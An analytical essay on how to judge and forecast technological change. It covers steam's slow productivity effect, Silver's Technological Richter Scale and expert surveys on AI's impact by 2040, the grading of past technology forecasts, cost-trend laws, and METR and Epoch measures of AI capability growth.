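Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* concludes that people can easily overstate the benefits of new things. Comparing AI with the alternatives would help in judging it too, since the value of having a model do a task depends on what it would have cost to use a person or older software.

### How little steam added, and how late

Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of British labour productivity. He counted both the growing number of engines per worker and the falling cost of the power they supplied. For the second part, he used a version of Fogel's social saving that compared the cost of steam power with what it would have been using older steam engines. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this £3.90 reduction saved about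 £38 million a year, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over the forty years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

The table gives his estimates in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
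| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Over the full 150 years, these contributions made British workers about 23% more productive. Only about a twentieth of that gain came before 1830, so steam raised productivity very little during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Crafts estimates that Watt's engine took about 80 years to have its main effect, compared with about 40 for electricity after the first power stations. The abstract of the published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts steam's peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

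Crafts compared steam with computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States. From 1974 to 1990, a period known for weak productivity growth, these technologies added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, well above steam's best figure. By 2001 they had raised American output per hour by about 30%. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts thinks added nearly 0.2 points a year. Without that adjustment, the newer technologies would still have raised output per hour in 28 years by roughly as much as steam did in 150.

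These estimates leave out some indirect benefits. Better steam engines helped manufacturers concentrate in large towns, and steamships encouraged countries to specialise. Crafts expects that counting such effects would strengthen the finding that steam's influence came late, but he doesn't claim to know how fast Britain would have grown without steam. The accounts assign growth to the machines people actually used, but without steam those people might have invested in something else.

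Steam qualifies as a general-purpose technology, though it never dominated British growth. An economist with perfect statistics in 1830 would have found that steam was adding 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, and most of its effect was still to come.

### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It ranks technologies by social impact, as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes by magnitude. A blog post by thezvi, *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes his description of all ten levels.

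| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone carries out but never spreads | A family's better way to brine chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A product on sale, or a patent that someone buys |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windscreen wipers |
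| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
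| 10 | A technology that starts a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Like the earthquake scale, Silver's scale is logarithmic, so each level is ten times as large as the one below, and higher levels are rarer, with about ten 6s for every 7. (For earthquakes, the factor of ten applies to the size of the shaking, while the energy released rises about 32-fold.) The scale measures how large a change is, not whether it is good. At level 10, Silver's chart gives even odds of a very good or very bad outcome.

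If inventions at each level were exactly ten times rarer and had exactly ten times the impact of those one level below, every level would contribute the same total over a long period. A century might bring a hundred inventions at level 6 with an impact of 1 each, ten at level 7 with an impact of 10 each, and one at level 8 with an impact of 100, so each group would add 100. Incremental improvements would matter as much in total as the famous breakthroughs, though nobody has measured whether they do.

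The names of the levels are ambiguous when used to compare eras. If level 8, the "technology of the century", means the best of its century, every century has one, however little that technology achieved. If it means a fixed amount of impact, a fast century should have more of them than a slow one, and the tenfold rarity can't hold in every period. Silver's examples fit the second meaning better, since cars, electric power and the internet all arrived within little more than a hundred years.

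The scale's main weakness is that it has no unit of impact, so people place technologies on it by judgement. Silver puts blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, among the 7s. thezvi ran an online poll comparing it with several level 6 inventions, and blockchain lost so badly that he demoted it to "at best a low 6". He cites an estimate from the AI model Claude that microwave ovens have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, more than twice the $2 trillion value of all cryptocurrencies. This is weak evidence because it compares total past benefits with a current market price. He also thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8.

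A difference of one level is supposed to be a factor of ten, so these are large disagreements about familiar technologies. The classification of nuclear weapons depends heavily on the criterion. Silver puts them at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them to illustrate the lowest of their three levels because they changed mainly one part of life.

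### Where experts place AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the scale to ask how much AI will have changed society by the end of 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Each participant gave a probability for each level from 5 to 10, so the answers show uncertainty as well as a best guess.

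When the Forecasting Research Institute first asked the question, in the summer of 2025, experts on average gave a 32% chance that AI would reach level 9 or above, compared with 22% among the public. The institute asked again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts then gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost the same chances to levels 8, 9 and 10, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

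The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times allow a better comparison, because changes in the panel's membership don't affect it. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in the first round and level 8 in 2026.

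In their written explanations, participants disagreed about AI's current level as well as its future level. Some who expected a low level placed AI in 2025 at level 5 or 6 and called it an extension of the internet. A few who expected a high level argued that it had already reached level 8. Because the scale is logarithmic, their ratings of a technology they could all use differed by at least a factor of 100.

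Much of the dispute about 2040 concerned bottlenecks. One sceptic argued that as AI speeds up some activities, those it can't speed up will hold back the whole economy, just as a busy canal matters more when world shipping grows. Optimists replied that AI was spreading faster than earlier technologies and would help to improve itself. Similarly, thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at level 9, because a system that powerful could soon help to build one at level 10. The experts seem to disagree, since they consider level 9 about twice as likely as level 10.

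A reporting error in the 2025 paper does not affect these figures, because the Technological Richter Scale question asked people directly for the probability of each level. The error concerned a separate question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030, but reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism, and a forum writer called titotal wrote a full analysis of the mistake.

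### What a shift of 0.2 levels means

If each level is ten times the one below, a rise of *d* levels multiplies impact by 10^*d*. The experts' rise of 0.20 means an impact about 1.6 times as large, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 means about 2.5 times. These are substantial changes for nine months, but the calculation assumes that participants thought in factors of ten. The survey described the scale only as "roughly logarithmic". If any participants treated the levels as a simple ranking, their answers can't be converted into multiples.

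Many individual forecasts changed much more than the average. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so many people's opinions on this question were far from settled. The experts' average shift is still probably more than random noise. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels, and the average of 200 such changes would have a standard error of only about 0.06.

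Averaging levels also gives little weight to extreme outcomes. Moving 20% of the probability from level 7 to level 8 raises the average by 0.2, and so does moving 10% from level 8 to level 10. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below it, and a level 8 technology has an impact of 1, the first change adds 0.18 to the expected impact and the second adds 9.9, which is 55 times as much.

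The experts' 2026 probabilities give an expected impact of about 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or nearly 14 times that of a level 8 technology. About 80% of this comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The average level of 8.06 corresponds to an impact only 1.15 times that of level 8. The average level is more useful for planning for the typical outcome, while the probability of level 10, which is the hardest to estimate, is more useful for preparing for the largest possible changes.

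### Settling the question in 2040

Murphy and colleagues do not plan to resolve the question because they consider it inherently subjective. They offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful and informative explanations rather than for accuracy, so participants had less reason to be careful with their probabilities than in a tournament that scores forecasts.

A panel of judges could resolve a forecast of how transformative AI will be by 2040 fairly well. The organisers would publish a list of reference technologies now and give each a fixed level, such as 7 for credit cards, 8 for electricity and 9 for the printing press. In 2040, judges who had made no forecasts would compare AI with each one, much as Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen had scientists compare Nobel-winning discoveries. If most judges placed AI above credit cards, about equal to electricity and below the printing press,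 AI would be rated 8. The rating would still depend on judgement, but nobody could change the reference levels after seeing the result.

The judges would also need agreed facts, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, the effect of AI on death rates and the growth of output per hour. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a widespread rise in productivity as a key sign of transformative change. That would be a reasonable requirement for level 8, though Crafts's figures suggest it may be too strict for a technology that is still young.

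The organisers would have to decide whether to count only AI's effects up to 2040 or also the effects people still expected. At the end of 2040, ChatGPT will be 18 years old. Eighteen years after Watt's patent, steam was adding about 0.01 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth. At a similar age, electric motors had hardly begun to replace steam in American factories. Judges who counted only effects to date would have put both technologies well below level 8.

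## What graded forecasts from earlier decades show

Nobody can check the AI panel's forecasts until 2040, but the target dates of many older forecasts have passed. In the 1960s people predicted the technology of 2000, and in the 1990s they predicted that of 2020. Several researchers have since checked how much of it arrived. Their results show how well people judged the pace of change, and how much a forecast's score depends on who grades it.

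### How to grade an old forecast

A grader first turns a passage from a book into a checkable statement, then decides who will judge it, how to score a partial success and how far off the date may be. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out unusually explicit rules. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, and her colleagues extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. They counted a forecast as a success if the date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 could happen up to three years early or late.

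This tolerance can decide the grade. A 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Carbon dioxide reached that level around 2006, so a strict judge would mark the forecast wrong. Under the 30% rule, any year from 1992 to 2008 is close enough, so the forecast counts as right.

Small differences in wording matter just as much. By Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed. Yes-or-no grading also counts near misses as failures. A forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by a certain year would fail if they reached 36%.

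Many old forecasts are too vague for any rule to settle. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The forecasters didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be, so the judge must choose a threshold already knowing how good weather forecasts became, which leaves plenty of room for hindsight bias. A few predictions seem to describe things that already existed. In the same 1964 report, forecasters expected soldiers to carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood the forecasters.

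### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It included a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how the list had fared. Eight experts from science and industry independently rated every item on a five-point scale:

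| Rating | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not yet | It might still happen |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | The judge wonders what the forecasters were thinking |

About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. The best included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts, and least about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

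The averaging rule can fail a forecast that most judges thought had come true. If six of eight judges rate a forecast 2 and the other two rate it 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails. A rating of 1 can cancel out a 3, so a brilliant forecast could pass despite some dissent that would make a merely correct one fail. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, an assessment for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that averages are technically inappropriate for a scale that only ranks, but guesses that they did not change the overall picture much. Mullins's results support his guess. Using quite different rules, she found that 12 of the 32 forecasts she could check from the same book (38%) had succeeded.

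Luke Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected. It is easier to compare the score with the forecasters' own confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They might have meant only that most of the items had a good chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each of the hundred items on the first list at least that likely. If so, they expected more than 83 successes and got about 45, which Muehlhauser calls huge overconfidence. He seems to be right, although a more lenient averaging rule would have narrowed the gap somewhat.

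### Computers and everything else

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including aerospace, health, materials and defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other fields.

He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and lower costs let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going. But Kahn and Wiener put business computers and human hibernation on the same list of very likely innovations. The overall figure of 45% is a poor guide to progress in any of these fields, because a forecaster in 1967 who expected all technology to advance like computing would have expected far too much of medicine and transport, and one who took those fields as typical would have expected too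 little of computing.

A forecast based on a visible trend can still be wrong. By 1967 aircraft had been getting faster for decades, but airliners soon stopped getting faster. Albright also looked for his explanation after he knew which field had done best, so it needs to be tested on other forecasts.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally.

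The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap does not depend on generous marking, because when only scores above a half count as correct, 84% of the first group and 63% of the second are correct. Two sets of judges, working on forecasts made about thirty years apart, found the same divide, which makes Albright's explanation more credible.

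The headline score is less reliable. Kott and Perconti also report 81% accuracy when they count every forecast that was at least half right, and 89% when they count those that pointed to a promising line of research that people were still pursuing. The 89% means little, because a forecast of fusion power would have passed that test at almost any time since the 1950s.

Kott and Perconti contrast their results with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference may come from the scoring rules. Fye's team required the event to happen close to the predicted year, whereas Kott and Perconti's judges accepted any date up to 2020 and counted a tested system as enough. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements. But they removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds"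 into a flat prediction, which made some forecasts harder to satisfy.

Fye's team had found that forecasts did much better at shorter range, where 38% to 39% succeeded. In Mullins's follow-up, however, about a third succeeded whether they looked ahead ten years, 11 to 20 years or more than 20. But the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so equal success rates do not mean that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

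### Kurzweil and the science-fiction writers

Ray Kurzweil's predictions are a useful test because he dated them and drew them from the theory of accelerating progress that his plot of milestones illustrates. *Assessing Kurzweil* divided the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", against 46% "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil's own count was 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147 by another tally.

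Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. This time 34 volunteers graded 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the verdicts were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Several of the worst misses involved virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into the eye.

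A forecaster who overestimates a growth rate should expect to make larger errors over longer periods. If someone predicts that a quantity will double every year but it doubles every two years, the forecast is 32 times too high after ten years and about 1,000 times too high after twenty. This may explain part of the decline in Kurzweil's accuracy, though his predictions for 2019 could also have been bolder.

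Famous forecasters are a biased sample, since some of them are famous for having been right. In 2014 the press celebrated the accuracy of Isaac Asimov's 1964 article about the world fifty years on, but Kott and Perconti knew of no attempt to score it. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a way of reducing this bias, which was to have the consultancy Arb Research grade predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three had thought hard about technology but had not become famous by predicting it correctly. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judged that their nonfiction predictions overall "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

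That verdict is rough, but it is probably fairer than one based on a single famous article. It also fits the other results. People who think carefully about technology decades ahead seem to get a fair number of things right, but far fewer than they or their admirers believe.

### Why graders disagree

One group scored the predictions at 30%, another scored the same predictions at 42%, and their author scored them at 94%. Comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggest several reasons for the differences, including bias.

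Graders differ in how they divide a text into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50% if it counts as two predictions and zero if it counts as one. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, one grader may count four errors and another only one.

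Judges also read ordinary words differently. A statement that people "use" some device could mean that everyone does, that most people do or that a shop somewhere sells it. One commenter suspected that Kurzweil called things common as soon as they were commercially available, whatever they cost and however few people had them. Another thought it unfair to mark his solar power prediction wrong for being two or three years early. Judges may also be wrong about the present because they haven't heard of a new product or, in Kurzweil's case, because they overestimate how widespread it is.

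Even when judges agree on all this, the totals can mislead, because the volunteers' percentages are shares of verdicts, not of predictions. Suppose four judges grade four statements, and each judge marks only one as true, with no two choosing the same one. A quarter of the verdicts are "true", but three of the four judges reject each statement.

Grading also takes a lot of time. *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes an attempt to automate parts of Arb Research's work with language models, which could make it practical to score many more forecasters. A model could apply the same rules to everyone, but somebody would still have to decide whether the road prediction was one statement or two.

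### Extending cost trends

If Albright is right that steady trends made computing predictable, extending a trend should work better than asking experts, and in Mullins's data it did. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80), and those from expert opinion 16% (10 of 61). However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and success rates in the three documents that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% to 68%. The gap may therefore be due as much to differences between the documents as to the methods.

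Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. This is wrong for expert opinion, which scored below 21%. Her test could only detect methods that were significantly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method was better.

Cost records allow a cleaner test. When Farmer and Lafond checked forecasts from past dates against later costs, they covered 53 technologies and used the random walk with drift:

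ln yₜ₊₁ = ln yₜ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in its logarithm (negative if the cost is falling) and nₜ is a random shock. Because shocks persist, a shortage that doubles this year's cost also doubles the forecast for every later year. In the full version, each shock also affects the following year's change.

Suppose a technology costs 100 today, its cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 30 years, and a typical yearly shock is 15%. The error formula for the simple version gives these forecasts:

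| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 to 105 |
| 5 | 61 | 42 to 87 |
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 64 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 to 32 |

After one year the top of the range is about 1.4 times the bottom, and after twenty years almost six times. Even so, a large fall over twenty years is fairly safe to predict. Farmer and Lafond found that once they adjusted for how volatile each technology was, the forecast errors for all 53 technologies followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the record of many technologies to estimate how wrong a forecast for one is likely to be.

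The main alternative to this method is Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In a 2013 comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon, so each extra year added more error than the one before.

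The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year under either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had an error of similar size in the same direction.

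The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters most when production speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law, a government could make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it, while under Moore's law the cost would fall with time at the same rate however much the government bought. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) ranks them as the two best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs. It cites a study of the Second World War in which higher demand pushed prices down, yet an exponential trend predicted about as well as Wright's law.

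Neither law can be used to predict when something new will appear. In 1967, for example, there was no cost data on human hibernation to extrapolate from. Even a perfect forecast of a product's cost doesn't show how people will use the product.

### The forecasts nobody could score

Mullins considered 761 forecasts specific enough to assess. Her team could establish the outcomes of only 435, of which 152 (35%) had succeeded. The true success rate would be 20% if all the forecasts they could not check had failed, and 63% if all of them had succeeded. The checkable forecasts are unlikely to be typical, because good records exist mainly for things that governments measure, such as population. The forecasts came from documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen partly for their analytical rigour, so ordinary predictions were probably even vaguer.

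Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters seldom stated how confident they were and often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work. Without stated probabilities, a score of 50% could come from a forecaster who was sensibly unsure or one who was certain of everything. Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement avoids most of these problems, but the "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 results mostly looked three to five years ahead and were about topics such as elections and defence spending, not inventions.

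Grading predictions also misses developments the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their study, because an army that overlooks an important weapon may be in as much trouble as one that expects the wrong weapon.

Cost records also underrepresent failures. Researchers can test a trend only if somebody recorded prices for many years, which rarely happens with a product that fails early. The 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's study therefore probably make progress look more dependable than it is for a typical new invention.

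## Judging and forecasting the pace of AI progress

The most accurate old forecasts extended trends that were already visible at the time. People disagree about the current trend in AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, many users and commentators called it a small step. Some disliked its tone or missed the older models it replaced. Others thought it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. If they were right, progress had slowed, and forecasts of very powerful AI within a few years looked doubtful.

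Epoch AI compared the two leaps on benchmarks that were widely cited in the field at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with. It found dramatic gains both times. It needed different tests for each leap because models were already scoring near the maximum on the older ones. Before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI's o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test.

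Epoch measured the gains in percentage points and warns that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Choosing tests that the older model did badly on also leaves room for a large gain. The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could do many things GPT-4 could not, but weak evidence about which leap was larger.

### Measuring the leaps by task length

METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert takes, and the tasks are mostly in software. In the formula that Ge and colleagues give, a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

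p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first gain was larger but took longer, about 34 months compared with 29. A 36-fold gain is 5.17 doublings and a 25-fold gain is 4.64, so the time horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. Progress was slightly faster in the second period, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence of acceleration.

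METR has since revised its set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives newer time horizon estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold gain with a doubling time of about 5.3 months. On either set of estimates, the leap to GPT-5 was far larger in absolute terms, adding hours to the time horizon where the leap to GPT-4 had added only minutes. On this evidence, progress did not slow between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

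### Why a large gain felt small

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

A user who always had the best model received the improvement in small steps. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scores 150.0, which is 23.8 points higher than GPT-4's 126.2. But OpenAI had released o3-pro, which scores 147.5, two months before GPT-5. Someone already using o3-pro gained only 2.5 points from the new model, about a tenth of the total gain since GPT-4. By contrast, someone who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 gained about 9 points at once, based on the scores of the June versions of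 both.

The same thing happened after GPT-5. Between August 2025 and June 2026, seven models in turn raised the record from 150.0 to 162.5, by an average of 1.8 points each. Epoch's 90% range for a single recent model is typically about five points wide, so any one of these gains could be partly noise. No single release stands out the way GPT-4 did, but together they added 12.5 points in ten months, more than half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

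Some users really did see little change in their own work, and a higher score on an index doesn't make them wrong. Suppose one model has a time horizon of 3 hours, like GPT-5, and a later one has a time horizon of 12 hours. With β at 0.85, which fits METR's figures for one recent model, METR's formula gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | 3-hour time horizon | 12-hour time horizon |
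|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 59% |

Someone who hands over a full day's programming would succeed almost twice as often, but someone who asks for ten-minute jobs might not notice the improvement. Success rates for emails and short questions were already near the maximum before GPT-5, so people who mainly wanted help with those had accurate grounds for disappointment about their own uses. Their disappointment was poor evidence about the longest tasks, where most of the recent gains have come.

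### One record on several scales

Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale, even for the same models. The table below combines Epoch's index scores with the METR estimates that Lee reports. In those estimates, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a time horizon of 40 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering.)

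| Period | ECI points gained per year | Time horizon gained per month | Doubling time of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 9.3 | 1.7 minutes | 6.4 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 11.5 | 18 minutes | 3.5 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (August 2025 to February 2026) | 10.0 | 90 minutes | 3.0 months |

Measured in minutes gained per month, progress became more than fifty times faster, but that figure would have risen even if the doubling time had stayed constant. On a logarithmic scale, acceleration means a shorter doubling time, and by that standard the pace roughly doubled. On the ECI, the pace hardly changed. The last ECI figure is a little low because it uses Opus 4.6, which did not lead the index. Using GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released the same day and did lead, would raise the figure to 12.5.

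The ECI behaves more like the logarithm of task length than task length itself, so linear growth in the index and exponential growth in time horizons can describe the same progress. Because the index has no true zero, gains should be compared in points, not percentages, and nobody has established that a one-point gain represents as much progress at 130 as at 160.

Epoch AI measures the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a line to the scores of models that set a new record. The scores of record-setting reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning from GPT-4 onwards. The switch to reasoning models therefore accelerated progress on this scale.

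Part of the increase may come from where the first line starts. The Decoder notes that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its rivals at launch. A trend that starts with an unusually strong model will look slow. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 120.8 to 130.1. The average gain between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the last model on the older trend, was 5.8 points a year. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its range, the gain was 8.6 points a year, and reasoning models have improved about 1.6 times as fast rather than 2.3 times.

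Epoch AI's earlier report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it checked: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for each kind of model, fitted best, but several upward curves fitted nearly as well. The choice affects forecasts considerably, because two lines imply that the new pace will continue until something else changes, while an upward curve implies that each year will bring more progress than the last.

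The latest record in Epoch's data is 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat it, though the trend line had reached 164.5 by then. Two-month gaps between records are common, and the 90% range for a new record at that date extended as low as 161.2, so this isn't a sign of a slowdown. If the trend has held, the record in early December should be about 169, with a range of 165 to 175.

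On a benchmark with a maximum score, progress can look much more dramatic when measured by the score than by the failure rate. Suppose the best model scores 1% on a new test in March and 80% in November. The score has risen 80-fold, but the failure rate has fallen only about fivefold, from 99% to 20%.

On that scale, acceleration means gaining more points per month than before, which can't last because only 20 points remain. Such a result would show that models had learned to do a kind of task they used to fail, but not whether AI in general was improving faster, because scores that start near zero on a test and end near the top almost always rise slowly at first and then quickly.

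### Is the growth exponential?

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and disputed the claim that time horizons grow exponentially. METR had said that such a curve would put the *inflection point*, where growth stops speeding up in absolute terms, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They acknowledged that exponential growth was still plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

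Much of the disagreement comes from the scale on which each side measured errors. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half is then an error of 2 minutes, and missing a 3-hour horizon by half is an error of 90 minutes. The larger error, once squared, counts about 2,000 times as much, so their S-curve depends almost entirely on the last few models.

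New data soon contradicted that curve. A symmetrical S-curve reaches half its maximum height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection and had a time horizon of about 3 hours, so the curve's maximum should have been no more than about 6 hours. The same week the paper appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range starting at 5 hours, but a later Anthropic model, Mythos, reached about 16 hours.

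Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a language model's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own S-curve. They estimate that the basic model passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. In this model, ability grows steadily while reasoning takes over from the basic model, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. This resembles Kurzweil's series of S-curves, except that Kurzweil assumes another curve will always follow.

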